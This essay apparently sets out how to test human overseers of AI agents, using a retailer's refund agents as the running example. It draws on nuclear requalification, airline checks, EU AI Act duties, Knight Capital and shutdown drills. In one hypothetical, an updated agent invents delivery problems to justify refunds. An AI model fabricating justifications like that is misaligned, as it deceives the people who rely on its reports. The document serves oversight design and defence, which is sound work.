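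Operators also go through at least two simulator scenarios with their crew, each with at least five malfunctions, one major disturbance of the plant and two critical tasks. In a refund version, the payment history might go down, a faulty update might produce duplicates and the block button might stop responding, all in one afternoon.

These tests cover many kinds of problem but are too short to measure a catch rate. Someone who succeeds at only 55% of such tasks has a 5% chance of passing all five. The nuclear system instead relies on varying the subjects from year to year, training operators between tests and observing them at work. A refund approver makes hundreds of similar decisions a week, so a statistical test is more practical for that job. The technical responder's job is closer to a nuclear operator's, so a few varied, difficult scenarios would suit it better.

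If an operator fails, the NRC expects the plant to take them off licensed duties until they complete remedial training and pass a new test. The new test has to be as broad as the original. An operator who failed on one malfunction must not simply practise and repeat that malfunction, because the failure may be a sign of wider weakness.

Plants write and grade most of these tests themselves. The NRC used to examine each operator during the term of a licence, but it dropped this requirement in March 1994 to concentrate on how well plants run their own programmes (*Information Notice No. 95-24*, 1995). A plant that is short of operators has a reason to pass them, and the 20% threshold adds another reason to keep tests easy. To counter this, NRC inspectors visit every two years, watch a test in progress and check whether they agree with each pass or fail decision they observe. They also review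 the test items, and flaws in more than 20% of them may count as a deficiency. A deployer could ask another department or an outside assessor to check its own tests in the same way.

The simulator scenarios are also a weak test of individuals. Under the NRC's method, which plants may use, an operator passes the scenarios if the crew as a whole performs satisfactorily, so a strong colleague can make up for a weak operator's performance. The five individual tasks are partly a safeguard against this.

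The word "annual" needs a definition. In its published answers, the NRC accepts a test in December 2023 followed by another in June 2025, 18 months later. The retailer can avoid such a long gap by requiring tests "no more than 12 months apart".

### Newer reactors and airline pilots

In March 2026 the NRC unveiled Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for advanced reactors (Marshall and Camacho, 2026, *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*). The rules treat operators differently depending on how much a plant's safety relies on them.

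eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program* covers operators with individual licences. They take a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months. The rule does not prescribe a written paper and an annual operating test. The plant proposes the methods and pass criteria, which must be "valid and reliable", and the NRC has to approve them. An operator who fails, or does not finish, must stop licensed work until they have completed any remedial training and passed a retake.

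eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* covers "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, which are designed to control accidents without relying on their operators. Here the plant also proposes how often to test, and it may waive an examination if its approved programme allows this. The operators still have to prove their competence, and those who fail still come off duty. So the rules relax the interval and the format more than the principle.

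Airlines test their pilots more often. Under section 121.441 of the federal aviation regulations, a captain needs a proficiency check every 12 months, and either a check or approved simulator training every six months. The check covers manoeuvres such as handling an engine failure, usually in a simulator, where captains can be tested on emergencies that might never occur on a real flight. Once a year, a check pilot also watches the captain on an ordinary flight to see how the captain works on a normal day.

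| | Existing reactors | Part 53, individual licence | Part 53, self-reliant facility | US airline captains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Operating test every year; programme of up to 24 months | At most 24 months | Proposed by the plant and approved by the NRC | Check every 12 months; check or simulator training every 6 |
| Format | Written examination and operating test | Proposed by the plant and approved by the NRC | Proposed by the plant and approved by the NRC | Set manoeuvres, plus an observed flight |
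| After failure | Retraining and a new test | Off duty until the operator passes a retake | Off duty until the operator passes a retake | Off duty until the pilot passes a check |
| Recent practice | Fixed minimum of shifts | Plant's own programme, approved by the NRC | Plant's own programme | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days |

An airline examiner may also give a pilot extra training during the check and let the pilot repeat a failed manoeuvre. This makes sense for a skill such as landing with one engine, where the examiner wants to know that the pilot can do it by the end of the day. It would not work for fault detection, because once an assessor has pointed out a missed duplicate, the approver's second attempt cannot show whether they would have noticed it alone.

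Part 53 gives a deployer a reasonable way to decide how much testing each role needs. An approver can let a bad refund through even if the system holds every payment until someone acts, so the refund system is self-reliant only if its design also limits that loss, for example by capping what any approval can pay out. With such a limit, the retailer could justify a shorter test or a longer interval between tests.

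### When to test again

Nobody has established how long an overseer's test result stays valid. The intervals in aviation and nuclear power range from six months to two years and reflect judgement as much as evidence. EPRI reports that NRC staff doubted whether the ultrasonic inspectors who requalified every three years stayed proficient for that long. The retailer could sensibly start with a full test every year and a shorter one six months after each. If scores have hardly changed after several rounds, it can lengthen the interval.

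An approver whose absence takes them below the minimum of recent practice should also take a short test after the supervised shifts, because working 40 hours beside a colleague does not prove that the skill has returned.

Poor results at work can also justify a retest, but a single miss is weak evidence of incompetence. An approver who catches 90% of faults will miss at least one of the next ten about 65% of the time, but will miss four or more only about 1% of the time. The retailer could therefore require a retest after four misses in ten known faults. A single miss should lead to a retest only if it was very serious or if the approver clearly did not look at the records.

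A new version of the AI model is the hardest case, because it can change the faults an approver needs to catch. Suppose an update stops the agents from entering wrong amounts, but they start inventing delivery problems to justify refunds. An approver who passed last month has not been tested on the new fault. The remaining faults may also be harder to spot, even if there are fewer of them. A nuclear operator's licence is valid only for the plant named in it, and the retailer's certificate should likewise name the role, the screen and the version of the agents it covers.

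Retesting everyone for 20 hours after each update would be impractical if updates arrive every month. The retailer can first run the new version on old refunds and compare its errors with those in the test. If the errors are of the same kinds and no harder to see, the retailer can keep the old test results. If a new kind of error appears, each approver needs practice with it and a short test on it. Catching all of 14 such errors shows a detection rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence (0.8¹⁴ = 4.4%). However, an approver who catches 95% of them would fail this test about half the time, so a longer test that allows some misses is better if enough examples exist. Until all the approvers have passed, the retailer can keep the old version running or reserve the affected refunds for those who have passed.

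The test cases also have to change when the system does. The NRC warns that if a plant has changed its equipment but the simulator still represents the old design, an operator may demonstrate different skills from those the real plant requires. A refund test built from last year's errors has the same weakness, so the retailer should replace part of it after every major update and remove errors the agents no longer make.

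## Testing the whole oversight arrangement and meeting legal duties

Approvers who have each passed a competence test can still let duplicate refunds through when they work as a team. The competence test gives each of them a working screen, a steady 30 refunds an hour and no colleagues to depend on. The retailer has to test the people, screens, procedures and agents together to learn what happens when records load late, the supervisor is away or a faulty update floods the queue. This combined test can also help a deployer show that it meets its duties under the EU AI Act.

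### Why competent people can fail together

Nuclear engineers developed trials of this kind because testing the parts of a control room separately was not enough. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) argue in *Integrated System Validation* that a complex system's performance emerges from how its parts interact, so reliable parts do not guarantee a reliable whole. They cite research which found that incidents in such systems usually involved several small failures in combination and that some had gone unnoticed beforehand.

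They also quote an operator from Three Mile Island. The operators had no direct reading of how much water covered the reactor core and inferred it from the level in a connected tank. That level was high, so the operator concluded that the system held too much water, but water was escaping through a stuck valve. The operator had read the gauge correctly, and the emergency procedure relied on the same inference.

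Conflicting aims can also stop a competent person from acting. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, an operator did not start an emergency cooling method that the procedures called for. The method would have released radioactive water inside the containment building and led to a long shutdown for cleaning. A refund supervisor under pressure to keep the queue short faces a milder version of this conflict.

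The refund team could fail in similar ways without anyone scoring lower in an individual test. Customers might start phoning to say that the retailer has paid them twice, but the call centre might pass these reports on only at the end of an eight-hour shift. By then, the approvers would have reviewed another 240 risky refunds without knowing what to look for. An approver who spots the pattern may believe that only the supervisor can hold the queue, while the supervisor expects the approvers to do it. If two of the three overseers are ill, the third has to review risky refunds and watch the routine ones at the same time.

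### The steps of integrated system validation

Integrated system validation tests people, interface, procedures and technology together in a realistic trial, against criteria set beforehand. It follows verification, in which reviewers check the screens against the task analysis and design guidelines. A screen can pass verification because it contains every record the overseer needs, but still fail validation because overseers can't find the right one in time.

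In the trial, the validation team lets many things vary at once and checks whether performance stays acceptable, unlike a researcher, who usually changes one or two things and holds the rest constant to isolate a cause. O'Hara and colleagues recommend assuming that performance is not acceptable until the evidence shows otherwise. The criteria in NUREG-0711, which NRC staff use in their reviews, cover each step.

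**Team.** The people who run the trial must never have worked on the design, though they may have the same employer as the designers. At the retailer, this rules out the department that chose the agents and built the approval screen.

The simulator has to reproduce the whole interface, including screens that no scenario needs, because neighbouring displays can affect how people use the relevant ones. Lighting, noise and data delays should also match real conditions. For refunds, a copy of the live system would be enough, provided its records load as slowly as the real ones. The team checks the simulator before the trial starts.

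**Participants.** Participants should be people who will do the job, rather than trainers or engineers, and should vary in experience and age as the real staff do. The NRC criteria exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen because they are good. The trial covers both minimum and normal staffing. Participants receive the ordinary training until their performance is stable, but do not practise the test scenarios.

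**Scenarios.** The team can't test every situation, so it takes a sample that includes normal work, equipment failures and serious accidents. The sample also includes conditions that make errors likely, such as sudden rises or drops in workload, fatigue, or a procedure that doesn't fit what the operators see. O'Hara and colleagues warn against filling the sample with scenarios that are familiar, easy to stage or likely to end well. Each scenario needs a precise starting point, timed events, a rule for when to stop and scripted answers from anyone the participants might phone.

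**Measures.** A pass/fail measure decides whether the design is acceptable, and a diagnostic measure helps to explain the result. The plan has to label each measure as one or the other. The refund trial could use these:

| Measure | What it covers | Refund example | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the system stays within its limits | Money lost to bad refunds | Pass/fail |
| Main tasks | Detecting, diagnosing, deciding and acting | Minutes from the third matching fault to holding the queue | Pass/fail |
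| Use of the interface | Finding and arranging screens | Seconds needed to open the payment history | Diagnostic |
| Situation awareness | How well people's picture of events matches reality | Whether the team knows which refunds are on hold and why | Diagnostic |
| Workload | The demand that people experience | NASA-TLX ratings after each scenario | Diagnostic |

**Criteria.** The team sets a criterion for each measure in the plan and explains its basis, which can be an engineering requirement, one existing system that everybody accepts, the record of many earlier systems or expert judgement. For example, the retailer's finance department might set the largest tolerable loss as a requirement. The error rate of the staff who handled refunds before the agents arrived would be a benchmark.

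**Running the trial.** Crews should face a similar range of scenarios in different orders, so the easiest scenario does not always come first. Random assignment removes bias only when there are many crews, so the team balances the assignments by hand. Test staff who hope for a good result can give hints unintentionally, and participants may try harder because someone is watching. Standard briefings reduce these effects, and a pilot trial with different participants exposes faults in the method.

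If a crew misses a pass/fail criterion, the designers have to fix the problem before anyone accepts the design. The team then tests the fix, normally with the method that exposed the problem. It also considers whether several small problems add up to a serious one, and whether one bad screen is a sign of others. Someone who did not do the original analysis checks it. Barely meeting a criterion leaves too little margin, because performance may vary more in real work than in the trial.

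The report has to state the trial's limits. For example, a simulator may omit the kind of everyday conflict between safety and productivity that the operator at Davis-Besse faced.

### How much testing gives reasonable confidence

Crews and simulators are expensive, so a plant can run only a few trials. In February 2015, 28 specialists met in Charlotte, North Carolina, to discuss when such trials justify "reasonable confidence" in a control room. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) reports their debate. Existing guidance called for several crews and a range of scenarios but gave little help in deciding how many of each.

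If each crew has a 70% chance of handling a certain accident, four crews will all handle it 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Four successes out of four therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance is at least 47%. Running ten scenarios with the same four crews produces 40 results, but these carry less information than results from 40 separate crews because they come from the same people and the same screens.

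Many participants doubted that ordinary significance tests suited the problem. Some proposed Bayesian methods, which combine new results with earlier evidence. Others proposed equivalence testing, which checks whether a new design performs about as well as an accepted one. The deeper disagreement was about how a team should reach a verdict from its data.

Robert Fuld of the reactor company Westinghouse argued that validation tests a system's strength. It can prove that a design is not yet good enough, but it cannot prove that the design is safe, because a pass means only that the design has survived so far. He thought that confidence comes mainly from careful development before the trial and that repeating successful runs adds little. He wanted as few pass/fail criteria as possible, all based on safety limits, and a wide variety of diagnostic measures.

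Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, thought that checking scores against criteria was only the first step. The team also has to weigh conflicting results, look for patterns across crews and consider how well the simulator represented the plant. Skraaning compared this to a court trial, where people reach a verdict through structured argument because no formula can produce one.

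The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same result. Suppose one crew out of four fails a scenario. Some participants held that a design fails if any crew misses a main objective, while others said that a single failure without a pattern is an aberration. The second rule is risky with so few crews. If a quarter of all crews would fail, a test with four crews would produce exactly one failure 42% of the time, and a manager under pressure to open the plant could dismiss it each time.

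For AI oversight, it makes sense to combine Fuld's hard limits with Skraaning's broader judgement. Hard limits suit harms that the deployer can count, such as money lost, and they prevent people from explaining away a bad result. Broader judgement is useful when crews meet every criterion but in a worrying way, for example because one experienced person noticed everything. The group that makes this judgement should be independent of the group that wants to launch the system.

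The full trial also comes near the end of a project, when major changes are hard to make. Pedro Trueba Alonso of the engineering company Tecnatom raised this problem in a white paper that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published with the proceedings, and recommended testing individual parts earlier. The agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) develops this idea into a series of coordinated trials, which are expected to reduce risk and raise confidence. The retailer could try a paper sketch of the approval screen with two approvers, then a working screen with old refunds, and finally a full shift.

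The specialists also disagreed with the habit of testing only the control room. At Fukushima in 2011, much of the diagnosis and decision-making moved to emergency centres elsewhere. A serious failure of the refund agents would similarly involve the call centre, the bank and the executive who can stop the service, so at least one scenario should include them.

The workshop did not settle how much testing is enough. Several participants suggested comparing the conclusions of trials with the plant's later operating records to see whether the trials had predicted anything. As far as they knew, nobody had done this. *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes a large, full trial at the Olkiluoto 3 reactor in Finland, which has a fully digital control room.

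### A trial for the refund team

The retailer can easily replay thousands of old refunds, which gives it an advantage over a nuclear plant. It can therefore split its trial in two, with one part comparing many individual decisions statistically and the other putting whole shifts through a few difficult situations.

The retailer compares decisions made by the agents alone, by an approver alone, and by an approver who sees the agents' proposals. It should use customers' original requests, because a person working alone would also receive the requests that the agents refuse. It prepares two sets of 300 requests whose correct answers it knows.

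| Type of request | Number in each set |
|---|---|
| Valid, and the agents propose to pay | 240 |
| Valid, but the agents refuse | 10 |
| Invalid, but the agents propose to pay | 30 |
| Invalid, and the agents refuse | 20 |

Eight of the nine approvers take part, and the ninth helps with the pilot. Approvers would remember requests they had already judged, so four judge set A alone and set B with the agents, and the other four do the reverse. Half of each group judge their unaided set first. An approver working with the agents sees only the 270 requests that the agents propose to pay, as in the real job. At 30 requests an hour, each approver needs 19 hours for both conditions, and all eight need 152 hours.

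Invalid requests are much more common in these sets than in real work, so the retailer has to convert the results. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 real requests are invalid, and the agents would pay 20 of these and wrongly refuse 2% of valid requests. The invented results below are for 10,000 real requests.

| Arrangement | Bad refunds paid | Valid refunds refused or blocked | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
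| Agents alone | 20 | 199 | None |
| Approver alone | 6 | 398 | 250 hours |
| Both together | 4 | 297 | 244 hours |

The agents and the approver together do better than the approver alone on every measure. Compared with the agents alone, they prevent 16 bad refunds, but they also block 98 more valid ones and take 244 hours, or about 15 hours of review for each bad refund prevented. At €20 an hour, each one costs about €305 to prevent, not counting any losses from annoyed customers. If most bad refunds are for €50, the retailer would lose less money by checking only large refunds.

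The comparison can also show whether the agents' proposals mislead approvers. Suppose approvers catch 85% of the agents' faults when they work alone and 80% when they see the proposal. Each figure is based on 240 judgements, so a gap of five points could easily be chance. A gap of 20 points would be a good reason to hide the proposal until the approver has looked at the records. Approvers probably catch a smaller share of faults in daily work, where faults are rarer.

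In the other part of the trial, the nine approvers form three crews of three, each with a supervisor and a technical responder. Each crew works through five two-hour scenarios in a different order.

| Scenario | What it tests | Pass/fail criterion |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary morning with 40 refunds waiting | Normal work and the handover from the night | Meets the usual limits for faults, false alarms and waiting time |
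| A faulty update sends hundreds of duplicates | Recognising a pattern across cases | Holds the queue within ten minutes of the third matching fault |
| The payment history stops loading | Working without a key record | Approves no refund that needs the missing record |
| Two approvers are absent during a rush | Minimum staffing | Holds the excess refunds instead of skipping checks |
| A sales manager telephones to demand faster approvals while faults are rising | Authority under pressure | Keeps the queue on hold until the supervisor has found the cause |

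Each crew's scenario should use duplicates that look different, in case the crews talk. An observer notes what each person knew and when. If a crew holds the queue late because two people were each waiting for the other, the retailer should state in writing who may hold it, because more training in spotting duplicates will not help. The retailer should then run a new version of the scenario.

With only three crews, the scenarios are better for finding weaknesses than for showing that there are none. If each crew has a 70% chance of handling the faulty update, all three will handle it 34% of the time. The scenarios take 150 hours of staff time, which brings the whole trial to 302 hours, a little less than one week of the approvers' roster. Building the simulator and analysing the results would add to that.

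### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes its oversight duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and AI in products covered by those laws, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Coat refunds probably fall in neither group, so the retailer's trial would be voluntary. The program that the recruiter checks ranks job applicants, so it falls under Annex III.

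Article 14 concerns the design of the system and is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. Overseers need to be tested on these tasks, because a checklist can only confirm that the deployer has prepared for each one, not that overseers can do it.

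| Ability in Article 14(4) | What a checklist can confirm | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Training covers the known weaknesses | The share of known faults that overseers catch |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Overseers have received a warning | How much the catch rate falls when a wrong recommendation is visible |
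| Interpret the output correctly | The manual explains the output | The share of outputs that overseers explain correctly |
| Decide not to use an output, or override it | A policy grants the authority | The share of recognised faults that overseers override, including under pressure |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control exists | The time until harmful actions cease, measured in a drill |

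A safe state is a condition in which the system has halted or works only within limits, so that it does no further harm.

Article 14(5) adds a duty for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

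Whether the two people check "separately" affects how many false matches they both confirm. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But both may find the same faces hard. Suppose each wrongly confirms 2% of the easy false matches and 38% of the difficult ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each checker's average is still 20%, but both now confirm about 7%, even if their errors are otherwise independent. If the second checker simply agrees with the first, both confirm 20%. A second checker also rejects some correct matches. If each confirms 90% of correct matches, independent checkers will both confirm 81%. The Act sets no limit for any of these rates.

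Under Article 26(2), deployers have their own duty to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). These four requirements correspond to much of what human-factors engineers measure. Competence calls for a test of performance, and training calls for exercises based on the job. Authority means that the overseer can block an output without permission from somebody who wants it approved. Support plausibly includes enough time, rest, colleagues and working records, though the article does not list these.

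Companies often have much weaker evidence. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart may show who is responsible, but not whether that person has ever caught a fault.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of AI systems generally, including the retailer. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means. Article 26(2) still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence,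 so a company that gives everyone the same online course may satisfy Article 4 and still breach Article 26(2).

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The European Commission had proposed linking the start to the readiness of supporting measures such as standards, but A&O Shearman report that the final text sets fixed dates instead. The duties will therefore begin even if the standards are late.

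Two standards are meant to give more detail. EN 18229-1, part of a European framework for trustworthy AI, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 42105 is an international guide to human oversight. When Langer and colleagues discussed them in 2025, both were still in development, and ISO/IEC 42105 was a committee draft. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published non-binding guides in December 2025 without waiting for the standards, including one on human oversight and a manual of checklists. Such guidance helps a company organise its measures and documents, but a completed checklist doesn't show how many faults the company's overseers catch.

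Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum catch rate, no maximum false-alarm rate and no limit on overseers' workload or hours. They also do not specify how many cases a test should contain or how soon to repeat it after an update. Some of this flexibility is sensible, because detecting tumours needs a different standard from detecting spelling errors. But if a deployer never sets its own figures, neither it nor an inspector can tell whether its oversight is effective.

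### Checklists, experiments and a combination

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance with the oversight rules. An auditor can work through a checklist that asks, for example, whether a stop button exists and whether overseers have received training. Or researchers can run an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set time, and count the errors the overseers detect and correct.

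A checklist is inexpensive and easy to repeat across many systems, but it can confirm compliance without showing that oversight works. It is also hard to complete, because each requirement can lead to endless further items, such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest permissible session. An experiment tests directly whether oversight works, but it requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, time from the overseers and careful analysis. Its findings may not apply in another setting, and nobody has established how often to repeat it. Comparing several designs can take several studies.

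Langer and colleagues also worry that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any oversight arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. Uncertainty about what the law demands may also discourage small firms from using AI at all.

Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist's result is not clear enough. This would save money but miss the most dangerous case, in which the result is clear but wrong. In Anthropic's study, the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands had a prompt, a way to reject the command and time to read it, so an auditor could have ticked all three boxes. The possible harm and the amount of change are better reasons to run an experiment than an unclear checklist result.

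A workable combination for a deployer would have three levels:

- Every system gets a checklist, which can expose a missing stop control or an overseer without authority in an afternoon.
- Systems that can do moderate harm also get a short test with known faults, using the deployer's own overseers and their normal screen.
- Systems that can do serious harm get a full trial before launch, with criteria set in advance, and a shorter one after any update that changes the kinds of fault or the overseer's tasks.

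Providers and industry groups could share much of the cost. A provider that sells the same hiring software to 200 companies could run one large experiment on its screen and publish the method, the faults and the results. Each company would then need only a small test to check that its own recruiters do about as well under their own workload. The local test would still be necessary because the provider cannot know whether a recruiter has 15 seconds or 15 minutes for each applicant.

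### The objection that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

The legal scholar Ben Green raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect. The policies may then do harm. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, because a person is supposedly there to correct it, and they let the agency and the vendor blame that person when something goes wrong.

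Green therefore wants to move the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

Defenders of the EU rules can reply that the Act does not rely on oversight alone. High-risk systems must also meet requirements for risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 14 describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that persist despite these. The text of the Act therefore answers the charge that the law lets a human excuse any system, but Green's criticism still applies if authorities accept a named overseer as the remedy for a system that makes too many errors, instead of rejecting it for failing the other requirements.

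Another reply is that a person may have information that the system lacks, such as that an applicant's career gap was due to illness. That is a good reason to involve a person in such decisions, but not to make the same person responsible for thousands of outputs where they have no such extra information.

The strongest reply to Green is to accept much of the argument and test whether oversight works. Langer and colleagues cite Green when they propose testing oversight empirically, and a trial that also tests the AI working alone comes close to the proof that Green demands. If the overseers add nothing, the deployer can no longer count them as a safeguard and has to improve the system, restrict what it may do or withdraw it. But a trial can show only how well people catch faults in a system, not whether an agency should use it at all. An algorithm that ranks families for investigation may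 remain objectionable even if its overseers catch every error, and the decision whether to use it should be made through the public process that Green proposes.

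## Override and shutdown drills

A successful trial before launch shows that a team could stop the refund agents at that time. A year later, some of the staff will be new and others may have forgotten what to do. In a drill, overseers rehearse for a staged failure, and the deployer times and reviews their response. The drill gives overseers practice with an emergency they may never meet in ordinary work, and it shows the deployer whether they could still handle one.

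### Testing the control and drilling the people

A technical test checks the stop control itself. An engineer runs payments in a copy of the refund system, presses stop and checks that no more payments reach the ledger. This takes minutes and needs no overseers, so the retailer can repeat it after every update. A drill checks whether people would use the control in time, because a button that halts payments in two seconds is useless if the only person with a login can't be reached.

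In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (The Next Web). That takes a working control and somebody ready to use it, but laws deal mainly with the control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) objects that current US proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

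### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, an automated system at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million as a result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

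In the days before, a technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once activated it. When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer registered that an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

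Starting 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 automatic emails that identified the error. Nobody acted on them, as Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

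The technology team then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because those servers began to run the old function too. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

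The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Nobody can tell how much of it a drill would have prevented, but one that simulated a runaway system would probably have exposed the lack of a rule about disconnecting. The incident also shows why a team should stop a system before trying to repair it.

### A time budget for the refund agents

Suppose a faulty update makes the agents pay 200 routine refunds a minute in error, and the retailer can tolerate 2,000 such errors. The retailer then has ten minutes from the first wrong payment to stop the agents and confirm that they have stopped.

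The time limits that the retailer set for each role in training add up to more than that. The supervisor had ten minutes to hold the queue, the executive ten minutes to reach a decision and the technical responder five minutes to stop payments. If they acted one after another, all three could meet their limits and still take 25 minutes, during which the agents would pay 5,000 wrong refunds. The retailer therefore has to work out the total time from the harm it can tolerate, then divide that time among the steps. The table shows one such budget and the times from an invented drill.

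| Step | What has to happen | Budget (minutes) | Drill (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | The software raises an alert | 2 | 4 |
| Response | An overseer opens the alert and tells the supervisor | 1 | 0.5 |
| Diagnosis | The overseer establishes that payments are wrong | 2 | 3 |
| Authority | Somebody entitled to stop the agents decides to do so | 1 | 4 |
| Stop | The supervisor halts the agents | 1 | 0.5 |
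| Confirmation | The ledger shows no new agent payments for two minutes | 2 | 2 |
| Margin | | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 14 |

The budget runs until the stop is confirmed, because until then nobody knows whether it has worked. In the drill the stop worked immediately, so the wrong payments ended after 12 minutes, by which time there had been 2,400 of them.

### The drill from start to finish

The drill tests whether an ordinary shift can bring the agents to a safe state within ten minutes. For refunds, a safe state means that the agents pay nothing, the software holds every waiting request and the records stay intact. A supervisor, a technical responder and three overseers take part. A controller runs the drill, and an observer records the times. Staff know the week of the drill, but not the exact time or what will go wrong.

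The controller uses a copy of the refund system in which the agents normally pay 50 valid refunds a minute. An update then adds 200 duplicate refunds a minute. The software checks once a minute and raises an alert when the average over the last five minutes exceeds 200 refunds a minute. That average is 170 after three minutes of the fault and 210 after four, when the alert appears.

An overseer opens the alert within seconds but spends three minutes trying to find out why the agents are paying twice, when the supervisor only needs to know whether the payments are wrong. The supervisor, who believes that only the executive may stop the service, calls the executive, gets no answer, tries again and reaches a deputy four minutes later. The deputy agrees, and the supervisor presses stop. The overseer then checks the payment ledger to confirm that the payments have stopped, because the agents'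 own status page could show "stopped" while payments continue.

The drill continues after the halt, because customers are still asking for refunds. At 50 requests a minute, 3,000 arrive every hour. Three overseers who take 90 seconds per request can settle 120 of them, or 4%, so they cannot do all the agents' work by hand. The retailer has to decide beforehand whose refunds come first and what the call centre tells everyone else. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, similarly urges organisations to plan for an AI shutdown, which could disrupt their daily work. In the drill, the overseers process a dozen practice requests without the agents, which also shows whether their logins and forms still work.

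The technical responder restores the earlier version of the agents, and the executive decides whether to restart them. If restarted, the agents begin at ten payments a minute, and the overseers check the first 29. If all 29 are sound, the retailer can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of payments are faulty. That is not good enough for full speed, so the overseers keep checking samples while the rate rises in stages. If the agents cleared the whole backlog at once, they would set off the same alert again.

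The review takes place the same day, while people remember what they knew at each moment. It ends with a short list of changes, each with a person responsible and a date.

### What to change after 14 minutes

The staff opened the alert and pressed stop faster than planned, so telling them to hurry would not fix the largest delay. That delay came from the lack of a rule about who could authorize a stop. The retailer should let the supervisor stop the agents whenever an alert appears and a check finds a wrong payment. The supervisor would then inform the executive afterwards. This would cut the authority step from four minutes to one.

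The rule needs a definite trigger. The Bureau of AI blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that the summaries of emergency powers that California and members of Congress proposed in November 2026 do not specify what evidence would justify a shutdown. At the retailer, the overseer could check three random payments from the last minute, which would take two minutes at 40 seconds each. In the staged failure, 200 of every 250 payments are wrong, so the chance that all three are correct is less than 1% (0.2³).

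Averaging over two minutes instead of five would also make the alert appear sooner, after two minutes, though short bursts of genuine refunds would set it off more often. If the other steps take as long as before, the three changes bring the total down to eight minutes.

The team should then repeat the drill more than once, with different faults, because a single success is weak evidence.

If the agents could pay 2,000 wrong refunds in one minute, no team would be fast enough to stop them. The software would have to hold payments automatically, for example once the hour's total was 1,000 above normal. Staff would then practise confirming the halt, finding the cause and restarting.

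### Scenarios with complications

In the basic drill the fault is obvious, the stop works and stopping is right. Some drills should remove one of these conveniences.

A drill can simulate a partial failure, in which the stop reaches only seven of the eight servers running the agents. Wrong payments drop from 200 a minute to 25, and a relieved team may declare success. If 1,600 wrong refunds have already gone out, the last server uses up the remaining 400 in 16 minutes. The team passes only if it waits until the ledger shows no new payments. Another version uses a fault that adds only 20 wrong refunds a minute. The total is then 70 a minute, far too low to trigger the alert, so the team has to learn of the fault some other way, such as from customers' calls.

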